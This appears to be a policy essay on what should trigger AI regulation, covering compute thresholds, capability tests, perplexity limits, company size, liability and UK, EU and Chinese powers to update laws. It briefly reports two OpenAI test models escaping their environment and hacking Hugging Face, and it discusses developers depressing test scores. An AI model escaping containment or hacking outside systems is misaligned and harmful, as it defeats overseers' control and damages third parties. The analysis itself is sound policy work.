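Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. At that rate, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about 27 months later (8 × log₂ 10), so a later model could be just as dangerous and fall outside California's law.

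The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

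More recently, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cited Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the training after the main run. Some of those models had advanced frontier AI capabilities. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more. If so, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under SB 53 and keeps its company-wide duties, but its smaller models aren't "frontier models", so the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover them.

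Defenders of a fixed threshold could answer that it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, and that society has had time to prepare for what older ones could do. This is reasonable for some risks but less convincing for help with biological weapons, which doesn't become safer when more companies can provide it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", further weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the tokens takes 10¹² × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations. Training the student takes another 1.8 × 10²³. The total is about 1/85 of California's threshold, even though the student may have much of the teacher's capability. The version of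 the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. To enforce such a clause, a regulator would have to find out where a developer got its training data.

Finally, a model can perform better if it computes for longer during use, for example by reasoning at length or trying a task many times. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. None of this computation counts toward the training thresholds, and a customer can pay for more of it after release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Part of that gain comes from reinforcement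 learning, which SB 53 counts.

A lower threshold would offset some of the efficiency gains, but it would also cover more models that pose little danger. Regulators still wouldn't know how long customers will let a model reason.

### What a test-based trigger would need

A trigger based on tested capabilities would match lawmakers' concerns more closely. A law covering any model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, for example, would apply whether the model gained that ability through more compute, better training or distillation.

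The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model would help novices carry out a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the attack's main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. Some developers' voluntary frameworks already name the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, and explain how test results affect release decisions.

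To turn this into law, legislators would have to specify the task, the result that counts as dangerous, the tools and time the model gets, and who runs the test. Even then the result could be unclear. Suppose the law applies when a model raises novices' success rate by ten percentage points. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 20% succeed without the model and 35% with it. The difference is 15 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32, so the model may be well over the legal threshold or may not help at all. A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer and cost more.

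*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that measures of AI capability, unlike thermometers, lack units of constant size, so nobody can say whether one advance was twice as large as another. This is a serious problem for claims about the speed of progress, but less so for a legal trigger, which only has to place each model on one side of a line. The test must still track the danger, though, and a high score on a set of exam questions may not show that a model is dangerous.

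Developers could also deliberately lower a model's score by giving it poor instructions or withholding a useful tool. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A regulator would therefore need to run the tests itself or send independent testers.

A law that uses a test-based trigger also needs a second trigger, such as compute or company size, to determine which models developers must test. If duties began only once a model had failed the test, no developer would have a duty to run it.

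### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure called perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

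On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the limits could rest partly on perplexity. The limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could use perplexity as a legal trigger.

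Perplexity measures what training achieved, so it accounts for efficient training better than compute does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but isn't sure it is the right measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the others: developers can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more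 dangerous. It also reproduces these figures, in which a higher index means a more capable model:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A law that applied to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. The index is imperfect, for the reasons Lewis gives, and Kaplan works for a company that such limits would bind. But a flaw in the index is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap between two models with the same loss.

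Each company also measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable. A legal limit would require a common test text, which the regulator would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combined measure would be harder to game, but a developer would find it harder to predict whether its next model would cross the threshold.

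### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating large AI developers as companies. They suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. Bank supervisors similarly look at how a bank manages risk as a whole rather than licensing each loan.

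A company's spending changes more slowly than its products and already appears in its accounts. A developer can't easily avoid a spending trigger, because cutting its research spending below $1 billion would probably mean losing its place among the leaders. The trigger also exempts start-ups and universities.

An incident in July 2026 strengthens the case for regulating companies. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A law triggered by the features of a released product could not have prevented this, but a law that regulated the company could have required secure testing from the start.

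SB 53 measures a company's size by revenue, and it includes affiliates' revenue so that a developer can't split itself up to stay below $500 million. But a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded AI company that hasn't sold anything yet. In 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, at $32 billion when it had no product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, research spending, would be more likely to cover it.

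The main objection to a size-based trigger is that small firms can do large harm. Itai Tech, which Ofcom fined £50,000 over its nude-image service, was not a large AI company. A firm with five employees could download an open model, strip out its safeguards and sell the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with the most advanced systems, so these examples don't refute their proposal, but they show it can't replace rules for ordinary products. Size-based triggers usually decay as small firms become more capable, and this one will probably miss more harm as efficient training and distillation bring old frontier abilities within their reach.

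California may instead regulate AI companies of every size. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, this would include a firm with five employees, so the standards would have to be ones it could afford to meet.

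### When a chatbot injures someone

Harm-based law doesn't need a definition of an AI agent. US judges often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. It is careless to omit a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose asking a user to confirm each payment costs 2p in lost time, and would prevent a one-in-10,000 chance that the agent sends £500 to a fraudster. The expected loss is 5p, so the developer should have asked. The same test would apply to a chatbot, a browser or a product nobody has invented yet.

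The leading chatbot case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. Ofcom referred to the case in its 2024 letter about chatbots. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability did not apply because the app was a service.

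In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model because the model's design produces its words.

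The ruling never reached an appeals court. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle, as did families who had brought similar cases in other states. The settlements left open whether the app was defective or had caused the deaths. One trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Claims against OpenAI test the same law on a general assistant. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed that November. OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. But neither Raine's parents nor the states that sued OpenAI under consumer law have to show that ChatGPT fits a category in the chatbot statutes.

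Liability still covers only some harms and some suppliers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It compensates people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so an applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects can't claim under it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect the volunteer who published a faulty connector.

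A lawsuit also comes after the injury, and the injured person must prove what caused it. That can be very hard when an agent took 40 steps and kept no log. Liability also gives a company little incentive to prevent harm it can't pay for. If a firm with £1 million in assets causes £50 million of harm, its owners usually lose no more than the £1 million.

Lawmakers who write harm into a preventive statute must decide how much harm is enough to trigger it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and most of its reportable incidents require death, injury or an increase in that risk. The Hugging Face hack caused none of these, at least not obviously. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI was large enough for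 the law to cover, but the public learned of the hack only because the company disclosed it. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training and to incidents that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information.

### The Online Safety Act's duty of care

Another way to write harm into a preventive statute is to impose a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without listing the steps. On 3 November 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who helped shape the UK Online Safety Act how well this approach was working. The transcript is uncorrected, so the witnesses had not yet been able to amend their answers.

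Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government published its first plans for the Act in 2019, said that a list of dos and don'ts becomes "out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it", but that the Act's structure would survive. He admitted that he was not the most impartial observer. Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped persuade him, agreed that a duty based on principles helps a law last. She argued that companies design and control their services, so it is fair to make them responsible for the effects of those designs.

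The early results are discouraging. The committee's chair cited a recent Ofcom report showing that, nine months after the duties to protect children took effect, children were encountering about as much harmful content as before. Wright suggested that online harms were multiplying, so unchanged exposure might not mean the Act had failed. That is possible, but it would make the Act hard to judge on any evidence.

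The witnesses mainly blamed Ofcom. Wright said the Act allowed more action than the regulator was prepared to take. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, complained that Ofcom had said platforms need not look for illegal content proactively, although the Act requires them to prevent access to it. Woods observed that Ofcom had concentrated on takedown systems and age checks, two measures the Act specifically mentions.

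Woods's observation is a problem for Wright's argument, because if a regulator enforces mostly what the text specifies, an open-ended duty comes to resemble the list it was meant to replace. Ofcom may have good reasons for caution, since companies can challenge its decisions in court, and decisions based on a specific duty are easier to defend. A bolder regulator might enforce more under the same wording, but legislators can't count on having one.

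Wright's argument also concerns the duties, not the trigger. The Act's safety duties may be flexible, but they still depend on search or contact between users, so a private chatbot without search can fall outside them however foreseeable the harm. Woods acknowledged that the Act covers a particular segment of the market. Any statute that imposes a duty of care has to define who owes it, and this Act does so by the features of the service.

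### Comparing the triggers

In this table, the cost of avoidance is what a developer must give up to escape the law while leaving the danger in place.

| Trigger | Clarity before launch | Cost of avoidance | Fit with risk | Need for measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | High | Low for a minor feature, high for one that users want | Poor where the same harm occurs without the feature | Low |
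| Purpose | High for a specialised product, low for a general agent | Low if a disclaimer is enough | Good for uses that lawmakers foresaw | Low |
| Training compute | High | Falling, as efficient training and distillation improve | Weakening | Moderate: someone must count the operations |
| Tested capability | Low until the tests are complete | Low if the developer runs the tests, higher if outsiders do | Potentially very good | Very high |
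| Company size | High | High for a leading developer | Good for the conduct of large developers, poor for small firms | Low: the accounts supply most of it |
| Harm | Low | High, unless the company has few assets | Closest, but often only after the injury | High: a court must assess cause and loss |

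## Triggers that regulators can update

Every kind of trigger fits less well as products change, so a legislature may let someone else revise the trigger without a new statute. Governments mostly do this in four ways.

| Method | Who acts | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to amend the statute | A minister, usually with parliament's approval | Section 216A of the UK Online Safety Act | The purposes for which the minister may use the power |
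| List in an annex | An executive body | High-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act | The areas that the list may cover |
| Designation of a named service | A regulator | ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act | The definition that the service must meet |
| Periodic review | An executive body reports to the legislature | The European Commission's yearly review of Annex III | Everything, until someone acts on the review |

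The first two methods can change the trigger itself. Designation only applies an existing definition to a particular product, so the Commission could not have used it to cover a large chatbot that never searched the web. A review has no legal effect of its own, but it can make a gap harder for a government to ignore.

British lawyers call a power to amend a statute by regulations a Henry VIII clause, because Parliament gave that king's proclamations the force of law in 1539. The UK used one in 2026 to deal with chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover.

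### What ministers could already change

The *Online Safety Act 2023* included some powers of this kind from the start. For example, it lists kinds of content that are harmful to children, and a minister can add a new kind by regulations, but only if the minister considers that it presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

The same provision counts only the risk from user-generated content and search content. The drafters had planned much more for new harms than for new kinds of service. If a dangerous new diet spread on forums, ministers could add it to the list, and forums and search engines would have to protect children from it. The provider of a chatbot that recommended the diet in a private conversation would still have no such duty.

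### Thirty months from the Act to the new power

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | The Online Safety Act becomes law |
| 8 November 2024 | Ofcom's open letter explains which chatbots the Act covers |
| January 2026 | Ofcom opens its investigation of X over Grok |
| 16 February 2026 | The government announces new powers |
| 29 April 2026 | The Crime and Policing Act becomes law and adds section 216A |
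| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for a report to Parliament on progress |

The Grok case showed that Ofcom could not act against illegal images that a standalone chatbot made in private. In February 2026 the government said it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that it could require chatbots outside the Online Safety Act "to protect their users from illegal content", Pinsent Masons reported. The prime minister also announced wider powers over children's internet use that month, on 16 February, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world*.

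About 30 months passed between the original Act and the new power, almost 28 of them before the announcement. Parliament then took only ten weeks, partly because the government could attach the power to a bill it was already considering. So most of the delay was the time it took to recognise the gap and decide to close it. A standing power in the 2023 Act would have saved the ten weeks, and might have saved more if it had prompted ministers to act earlier.

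Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under section 216A by early December 2026. Woodhouse's 8 October briefing still described the Act as covering user-to-user and search services. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) points out the new section "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services. The Act therefore still imposes no duty to prevent illegal replies from a chatbot that has neither search nor sharing.

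The government must report on its progress by the end of December unless it lays draft regulations before then. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) predicted in May that the duties were unlikely to arrive before 2027. The rest of the Online Safety Act won't be fully in force until about mid-2027 either, according to Woodhouse, so the Act's trigger needed fixing before all its duties had begun.

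### What section 216A allows

The government's amendment in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* defines an "AI service" as an internet service "capable (or part of which is capable) of generating AI-generated content", whatever proportion of the service's content is AI-generated. It lets ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. These are the crimes that the Act treats as most important for companies to prevent, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud.

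For these purposes, regulations could:

- give AI services the illegal content duties of user-to-user or search services, or similar ones;
- require AI services to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to act against fraudulent advertisements;
- let Ofcom demand information from AI services, fine them and charge them fees;
- rewrite the Act's definitions, for example by treating an AI service as a user-to-user service;
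- exempt some kinds of AI service, or give different kinds different duties.

Ministers may not change what the Act means by "harm". If they extend the Act to services based abroad, they must keep its requirement that services have links with the UK. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations.

Ministers may also amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool. The Act leaves open whose intent counts when a chatbot's words would be a crime only if someone intended them, and ministers could use this power to settle that question.

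Section 216A spells out "AI" as "artificial intelligence" but doesn't define the term. Regulations may specify what "AI-generated" means. This is close to Casey and Lemley's advice that if a definition of AI is unavoidable, regulators should write it. Without a definition, nobody can yet say whether an old-fashioned autocomplete function makes a website an AI service.

### The new definition and the six versions

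All six versions of the imaginary assistant are AI services. The table shows what regulations could add to their existing duties.

| Version | Position under the 2023 Act | What section 216A could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Outside, unless it can generate pornography | Duties on illegal content in private replies |
| Live web search | Search service | Duties on illegal content in answers written without a search |
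| Group chat and sharing | User-to-user service | Duties on illegal content in private conversations |
| Memory and a persona | Same as chat only | Duties on illegal replies, but not on emotional dependence |
| Image and voice output | Outside, unless it can generate pornography | Duties on illegal images and speech that only the user encounters |
| A browser and payment tools | Depends on whether its browsing counts as search | Duties on illegal content it writes, and on its use for priority offences |

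The definition closes the gap by covering the chat-only assistant. It is also hard to avoid, because the assistant would still be an AI service if a developer removed search and group chat. It would stop being one only if it stopped generating content, which would make it useless.

The same breadth brings in products that have little to do with the problem. A recruitment website with a button that improves a CV is an AI service, and so is an email provider that drafts replies or a garden centre whose website has a small chatbot that answers questions about compost.

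None of these companies has new duties yet, because the definition only limits what ministers can regulate. Ministers could exempt writing aids or set a minimum number of users. The regulations will therefore contain the trigger that matters in practice, and the table of six versions may look quite different once ministers have written the regulations.

The definition also covers only internet services, so it probably doesn't cover a model that someone downloads and runs offline on a laptop. The Crime and Policing Act deals with some of those models separately. According to Osborne Clarke, the Act makes it an offence to make or supply image generators for child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images, and this applies to software as well as services.

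An agent's actions fit the definition awkwardly. The version with payment tools is an AI service because it writes text, but a payment isn't content. A model that outputs only mouse clicks might not generate content. The power over priority offences partly fills this gap, since ministers could require a developer to stop criminals from using its agent for fraud. However, a fraudster who deceives an agent with a fake restaurant page may not be "using" it. If the agent emailed a confidential file to the wrong person by mistake, there would normally be no offence, so section 216A would not help.

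### Why the power stops at illegal content

Suppose again that the assistant encourages a fifteen-year-old to stop eating. The Online Safety Act treats such material as harmful to children when it appears on a forum, but it isn't necessarily illegal. Ministers could use section 216A to the full and still not regulate that private conversation.

Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* criticises this limit, giving encouragement of self-harm or suicide as an example of dangerous but legal content. However, intentionally encouraging someone to take their own life is a crime, and Winston Taylor lists encouraging serious self-harm among the offences in the same Act. Encouragement from a chatbot may fall outside these offences because they depend on intent. Ministers could address that by changing how the Act treats bots, but they couldn't do the same for dieting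 advice or months of emotional manipulation, where there may be no crime.

The limit came partly from parliamentary procedure. In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), the law professor Lorna Woods explains that a rule on chatbots had to concern illegal activity to fit in a crime bill. Chatbots also raise mental health and addiction problems, so in Woods's words "you end up with a partial solution". A separate AI bill could have been broader but would probably have taken longer.

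### The criminal offence that the Lords approved

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted instead to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain kinds of content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). For adult users, the offence would have covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For children, it would also have covered the Online Safety Act's categories of harmful content, including encouragement of eating disorders. Companies would have had to assess and address identifiable risks before release, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

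The government opposed the offence because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the offence is not in the final Act. It would have covered the advice to stop eating, and would not have depended on search, sharing or a later decision by ministers. In those respects it fitted the danger better than section 216A.

But criminal law is a blunt way to regulate a general-purpose model. A developer can make harmful replies rarer, but can't guarantee that no user will obtain one. Much would therefore have depended on how courts treated a company that had tested its chatbot carefully and still missed something. A regulator can order improvements and allow for reasonable mistakes more easily than a prosecutor can. The offences covering abusive image generators avoid most of this difficulty, because they target tools made or adapted for a harmful purpose.

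### Children's access under section 214A

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which also became law on 29 April 2026, gave ministers a power that is not limited to illegal content. Under section 214A, which it added to the Online Safety Act, ministers can require specified internet services to restrict or prevent children's access to the whole service or to particular features, to protect children from a risk of harm. Winston Taylor's examples include daily time limits, curfews and restrictions on contact with strangers.

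Section 214A could therefore apply to the chatbot that gives dieting advice. Ministers could keep fifteen-year-olds off it, or perhaps have its memory and persona switched off for them. But the section concerns access, so it doesn't clearly allow ministers to require a developer to train a safer model. It also doesn't protect an eighteen-year-old who has the same conversation.

| | Section 216A | Section 214A |
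|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Anyone in the UK | Children below an age that ministers choose |
| Which harm | Illegal AI-generated content and priority offences | Any risk of harm to children |
| Which services | AI services | Any internet service that ministers specify |
| What ministers can require | Much of what the Act already requires of other services | Limits on access to services or features |
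| Must ministers use it? | No, but they must report on progress | Yes |

The trigger under section 214A will probably be feature-based again, since ministers have to specify which services and features to restrict. If they name "chatbots with a persona", for instance, developers can rename the persona. Unlike with an ordinary statute, ministers can revise the list when that happens.

Section 214A has a stricter timetable than section 216A. Ministers had three months to publish a progress statement, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) met that deadline in June. They then have twelve months to lay the first regulations before Parliament. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and have six more months, until about December 2027.

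The UK government announced on 15 June that it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same day, in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, that the restrictions were expected to extend to chatbots.

Ministers had justified these powers as a way to act quickly "rather than waiting years for new primary legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *“Growing up in the Online World” Consultation* (2026). But in September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, committed the government to new primary legislation, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). It would make major technology companies build protections into devices to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Sections 214A and 216A both concern internet services, which probably explains why ministers wanted a new Act for phones and tablets.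 A power to update a law may not cover a problem that moves to a different kind of product.

### The annexes of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the Commission a narrower power over its list of high-risk uses. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The use belongs to one of the eight areas already in the annex, such as employment or education.
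2. The use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list.

The Commission could therefore add a new kind of software for managing workers. It couldn't add companion chatbots or shopping agents as such, because neither belongs to any of the eight areas. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to amend the Act to add a new area.

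The Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether the annex needs new areas. If it changes the list, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by three months. Either of them can also withdraw the Commission's power to change the list. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them opposes this, whereas Section 216A has no expiry date.

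Another power lets the Commission change the compute threshold for models with systemic risk and add benchmarks to it. The Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. These updates could partly correct for a fixed threshold becoming outdated, if the Commission notices the problem in time. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold or the list of high-risk uses.

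The UK and EU powers leave different gaps. British ministers can rewrite almost any definition in the Online Safety Act, but only to address crime. The Commission can respond to serious harms that are legal, but only if they arise in one of the eight areas. A companion chatbot that manipulates adults without breaking the criminal law falls outside both powers.

### China's rule for each technology

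China usually writes a new rule when a new technology appears. Its internet regulator issues these rules with other government departments and doesn't need a vote in the legislature.

| In force | Technology | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Services that use algorithms to personalise, rank, filter, schedule or generate content |
| January 2023 | Deep synthesis | Services that use algorithms to produce or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes |
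| August 2023 | Generative AI | Services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China |

Draft rules on human-like interaction followed in December 2025.

This approach can be very fast. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, the regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April, and the final rules took effect in August. The final rules were more lenient than the draft. They did not cover companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and they softened a duty to guarantee that training data was accurate. The regulator evidently took some account of objections despite the short timetable.

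The triggers overlap, however, because a new rule doesn't replace the earlier ones. A public chatbot that recommends articles and draws pictures can fall under all three rules in the table. If it can influence public opinion, its developer must register the algorithm through a system that the 2022 rules created. The overlap makes a product with several features less likely to escape every rule, but the developer has to work out how the duties fit together.

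China's speed also depends on letting the regulator define a technology, write the duties and enforce them with few outside checks. Other countries may not want to copy this arrangement. Ohm argues that outdated laws are useful because they send a question back to elected legislators, but that argument hardly applies in China.

### Speed against scrutiny, certainty and fair access

Critics raise three main objections to Section 216A: that Parliament gets too little control, that companies can more easily challenge the resulting rules, and that lobbyists need to persuade only a few ministers. Yan reports versions of each.

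On the first, Woods told Yan that the proposals amounted to adding about a third again to the Online Safety Act. Parliament can debate draft regulations but must accept or reject them as a whole. It very rarely rejects them. A member who supports duties for chatbots but wants to exempt writing aids would have to vote to cover both or neither. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer, called the remaining supervision "extremely limited", but noted that the Act already let ministers extend the list of offences. The criminologist Elena Martellozzo replied that the powers weren't unlimited, because the amendments tied them to specific harms.

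Martellozzo is right about the harms, but the range of services is almost unlimited. Parliament approved a definition that covers both the garden centre's compost chatbot and the most popular assistants, and left ministers to distinguish between them. That choice usually gives a trigger its effect, so the objection about scrutiny is strong here. It would be weaker against the EU's power, which lets the Commission add individual uses to a list whose areas legislators have already chosen.

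Legal challenges are a worry because British courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the power Parliament gave ministers, though they can't strike down an Act of Parliament. If ministers used section 216A to limit how warmly a chatbot may speak, a developer could argue that warmth isn't illegal content, and would probably win. Regulations that stay close to the Act's existing duties will be safer from challenge.

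Developers also face uncertainty while they wait, because a company with a writing aid can't tell whether it will need a risk assessment next year or never. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects chatbots to need tailored rules, which would add complexity to an Act Fava already considers too prescriptive. Ministers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing drafts early and giving companies time to comply. Some uncertainty would remain even if ministers had no power to change the rules, since Parliament could still pass a new Act, as it did in 2026.

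The objection about lobbying is harder to assess. A company that wants an exemption can focus its lobbying on one department, and few people may notice a change to a draft before the vote. But companies have also obtained favourable exemptions in US state legislatures, so a longer process with more participants doesn't necessarily prevent this. Nandy's statement shows that private negotiation can also accompany primary legislation. Apple and Google made commitments after three months of talks with officials, and Nandy said the government would reconsider whether it needed the new law if companies introduced technical solutions first.

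Ministers have not used their new power quickly, which weakens the case for speed. Parliament granted it within ten weeks of the announcement, but more than seven months later no AI service appears to owe any duty because of it. China's regulator took about four months to turn a draft on generative AI into binding rules. Parliament could have given ministers the same flexibility and still set a deadline for regulations under section 216A, as it did for section 214A.
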